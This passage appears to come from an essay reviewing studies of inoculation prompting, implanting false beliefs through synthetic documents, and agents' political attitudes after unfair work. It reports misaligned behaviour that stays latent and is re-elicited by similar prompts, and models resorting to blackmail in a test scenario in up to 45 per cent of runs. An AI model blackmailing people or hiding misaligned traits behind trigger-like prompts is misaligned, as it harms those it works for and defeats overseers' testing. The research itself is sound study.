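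Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the responses less surprising. Fine-tuning makes the training responses more probable, and it changes the model more when those responses were improbable to begin with. Suppose a model can answer only in English or Spanish, and answers in Spanish with probability p. Under the standard training objective, the push towards Spanish is proportional to 1 − p. Without an instruction, p might be 0.01. With the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", p might be 0.95, so 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.05 and the push is about a twentieth as strong. The instruction doesn't make capital letters more probable, so the model still learns to use them.

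If this is right, what a model has already learned should affect what it learns next. Tan and colleagues tested this with a small Qwen model. They first taught it to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Then they trained it on capitalised Spanish answers, each preceded by "You are Bob". The model learned the capitals but not the Spanish, as if the prompt had mentioned Spanish directly. Without the first stage of training, the same prompt had no such effect. "You are Alice" was a much weaker substitute for an instruction about capitals, and Tan and colleagues don't know why.

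### Does the model's reading of its situation matter?

The Alice and Bob experiment is the clearest evidence that what a model already knows can affect which behaviour it learns from new examples. The model had learned a fact about Bob, which changed which of two habits it later showed in ordinary conversation.

It is less clear that permission causes the effect. The sentence about a malicious assistant describes a character who could be expected to write bad code, but it doesn't permit the model to write it. Betley's group had found that training on insecure code does much less harm when the examples present the code as educational. That looks like permission, but Tan and colleagues think this context works in the same way as their prompts. A model might represent that someone allowed the behaviour, or the instruction might only make the response more probable. The experiments do not distinguish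 between these explanations.

The day-care fine in Haifa may similarly have changed how parents understood a late arrival without changing how much they cared about teachers. In Anthropic's experiment, the instruction changed how a model generalised from cheating. The fine changed the parents' incentives and information together, whereas Tan and colleagues had more control because they changed a single sentence and kept every response the same. Anthropic's experiment offers less control than theirs, because in reinforcement learning a model produces its own training examples, and a new instruction can change those too.

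Lateness stayed high after the centres cancelled the fine, but removing the instruction after inoculation leaves the model behaving much as it did before training, at least with respect to the unwanted trait.

But the trait remains, since Tan and colleagues could bring misalignment back in their inoculated models with various instructions, including one about the security of the model's code that did not ask for anything harmful. *Inoculation Adapters* describes later work in which prompts similar in form to the original inoculation prompt brought misaligned behaviour back even when they meant the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt was more likely to do this if it put the network into an internal state like the one during training. This predicted the behaviour better than similarity of wording did. Its evidence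 is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models.

Bowles's test therefore gives a mixed result. The inoculated model seems not to have acquired the trait in ordinary new conversations, but it has in conversations that resemble its training. A developer who tested it only with ordinary questions would miss the trait. It would be misleading to call the model's goal harmful or harmless without specifying what instructions the model has received.

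Later work examined ways to reduce such leaks. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) used data in which 5 per cent of the examples were free of the unwanted trait. It gave those examples an ordinary prompt and inoculated only the others, which reduced leakage on average across six experiments but increased it in one. *Inoculation Adapters* replaces the prompt with a small set of extra weights that developers remove after training, so that no phrase remains to bring the trait back.

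*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested reinforcement learning, which Tan and colleagues had not done, and compared inoculation prompting with a related method applied earlier in training. Adding a set of instructions to every test question steeply increased misalignment in models that had received neither treatment, but barely changed it in models trained with inoculation prompts. Misalignment varied a great deal between training runs, so the average may not predict the result of the next run.

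### Teaching a model false facts

A more direct test of causal independence would change a model's beliefs and leave everything else alone. Nutter and colleagues came close. They taught Qwen3-14B five false claims by training it on invented documents that treated the claims as true, then had it choose between 500 outcomes, as Mazeika and colleagues had done.

They used two methods. In the first, they trained the finished assistant on the documents. In the second, which they call grafting, they trained the model as it was before assistant training, then added the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant. The table compares the two methods at a point where the false beliefs were about equally strong. The last column shows the average probability that the model picks whichever outcome it prefers, calculated from their measure of decisiveness.

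| Version of the model | Belief in the false claims (0–100) | Picks its preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 83% |
| Finished assistant trained on the documents | 84 | 67% |
| Grafted | 82 | 80% |

With the first method, the model's preferences became much weaker. The grafted model had nearly the same false beliefs but lost little of its decisiveness, so the training method must have caused most of the weakening. A researcher who had used only the first method might have concluded that false beliefs disrupt preferences.

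Training on invented documents can also disturb unrelated beliefs, which makes it hard to change one belief alone. In a related experiment, Nutter and colleagues used documents that described an assistant with a hidden habit. Qwen3-14B originally gave Harry Potter a 1 per cent chance of being real. That rose to 55 per cent after training on the documents by the first method, and to 25 per cent after grafting.

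A model that reversed its entire ranking would be exactly as decisive as before, so to test causal independence, researchers would need to compare the rankings themselves. They could train one copy of the model on documents falsely claiming that a certain clean-water charity wastes its money, and another copy on documents of the same style and length that overstate the length of a certain river. If the first copy ranked a gift to the charity lower, a belief would have changed an instrumental preference, which is ordinary. If that copy also came to care less about whether villages have clean water, and the second copy did not, the false claim would have changed a more basic preference.

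Training on documents can also promote values directly, though later training can weaken the effect. Nutter and colleagues examined a model with 120 billion parameters whose developers had trained it on documents about a constitution, a written statement of how an AI system should behave. They tested it in a scenario where it could resort to blackmail. The developers had reported that, before assistant training, the model never did so, while a comparison model trained without the documents did in 19 per cent of runs. After assistant training and reinforcement learning, Nutter and colleagues found rates of 32.5 per cent with the documents and 45 per cent without. The documents had affected behaviour in a new setting, but later training removed most of their protection.

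### Repetitive work and political attitudes

A model's situation can also change without further training. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Imas describes an experiment run with Andrew Hall and Jeremy Nguyen to test whether working conditions affect the political attitudes AI agents express. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each session, they told the model it was "Worker C" in a team of four and asked it to summarise a technical document.

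Half the agents had their work accepted quickly, with clear comments. For the other half, the manager rejected adequate summaries five or six times without saying what was wrong. The researchers also varied whether pay was equal, whether the manager was polite, and whether workers who performed poorly might be shut down and replaced. They tested every combination, then surveyed the agents' political views on a scale from 1 to 7.

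Agents whose work was repeatedly rejected expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy. The average shift was 2 to 5 per cent of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. The largest effect, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 0.6 standard deviations, which looks much bigger because the model's answers varied little between sessions. Sonnet also became more favourable to redistribution and trade unions, but the other two models did not. Pay and the manager's manners made no large difference in any of the three models.

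This resembles Karasek's finding that Swedish workers with passive jobs became more passive in politics, but it is much further from passing Bowles's test. The agents answered the survey in the same session, with the record of the rejections still in their context. Their weights had not changed, and a new session would have started with no trace of the experience. The expressed attitudes were state-dependent in Bowles's 2011 terms, and the main experiment does not show that they were endogenous.

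In a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, agents wrote short notes for future copies of themselves, and new agents received these notes before doing the easier version of the work. Those who received notes from agents whose work had been repeatedly rejected again expressed more radical attitudes, even though the notes rarely mentioned politics. The effect reached the new setting only because the notes carried information about the old one. Companies already let agents keep such notes between tasks, so the result could matter in practice whatever explains it.

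Imas accepts that role-play is a likely explanation. Models are trained on a great deal of text by and about people in tedious jobs, and may continue the text as such a person would. Some agents also wrote that they seemed to be in a study, and a political survey straight after unfair treatment strongly hints at what the researchers are looking for. Changed beliefs could also explain part of the result. An agent whose good work is rejected five times without explanation has evidence that its workplace is arbitrary, but not that society needs radical restructuring, which was the statement where the rejections had the largest effect.

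Researchers could give a fresh copy of the model the transcript of another agent's session and ask it the same survey questions. If reading about the rejections changed its answers as much as receiving them did, there would be no reason to attribute the shift to the agent's own experience of the work. Researchers could also clear the record of the earlier work and then give the agent a decision instead of a survey, such as ranking job applicants. With its weights unchanged and no note to read, the agent should decide exactly as it would have before the work.
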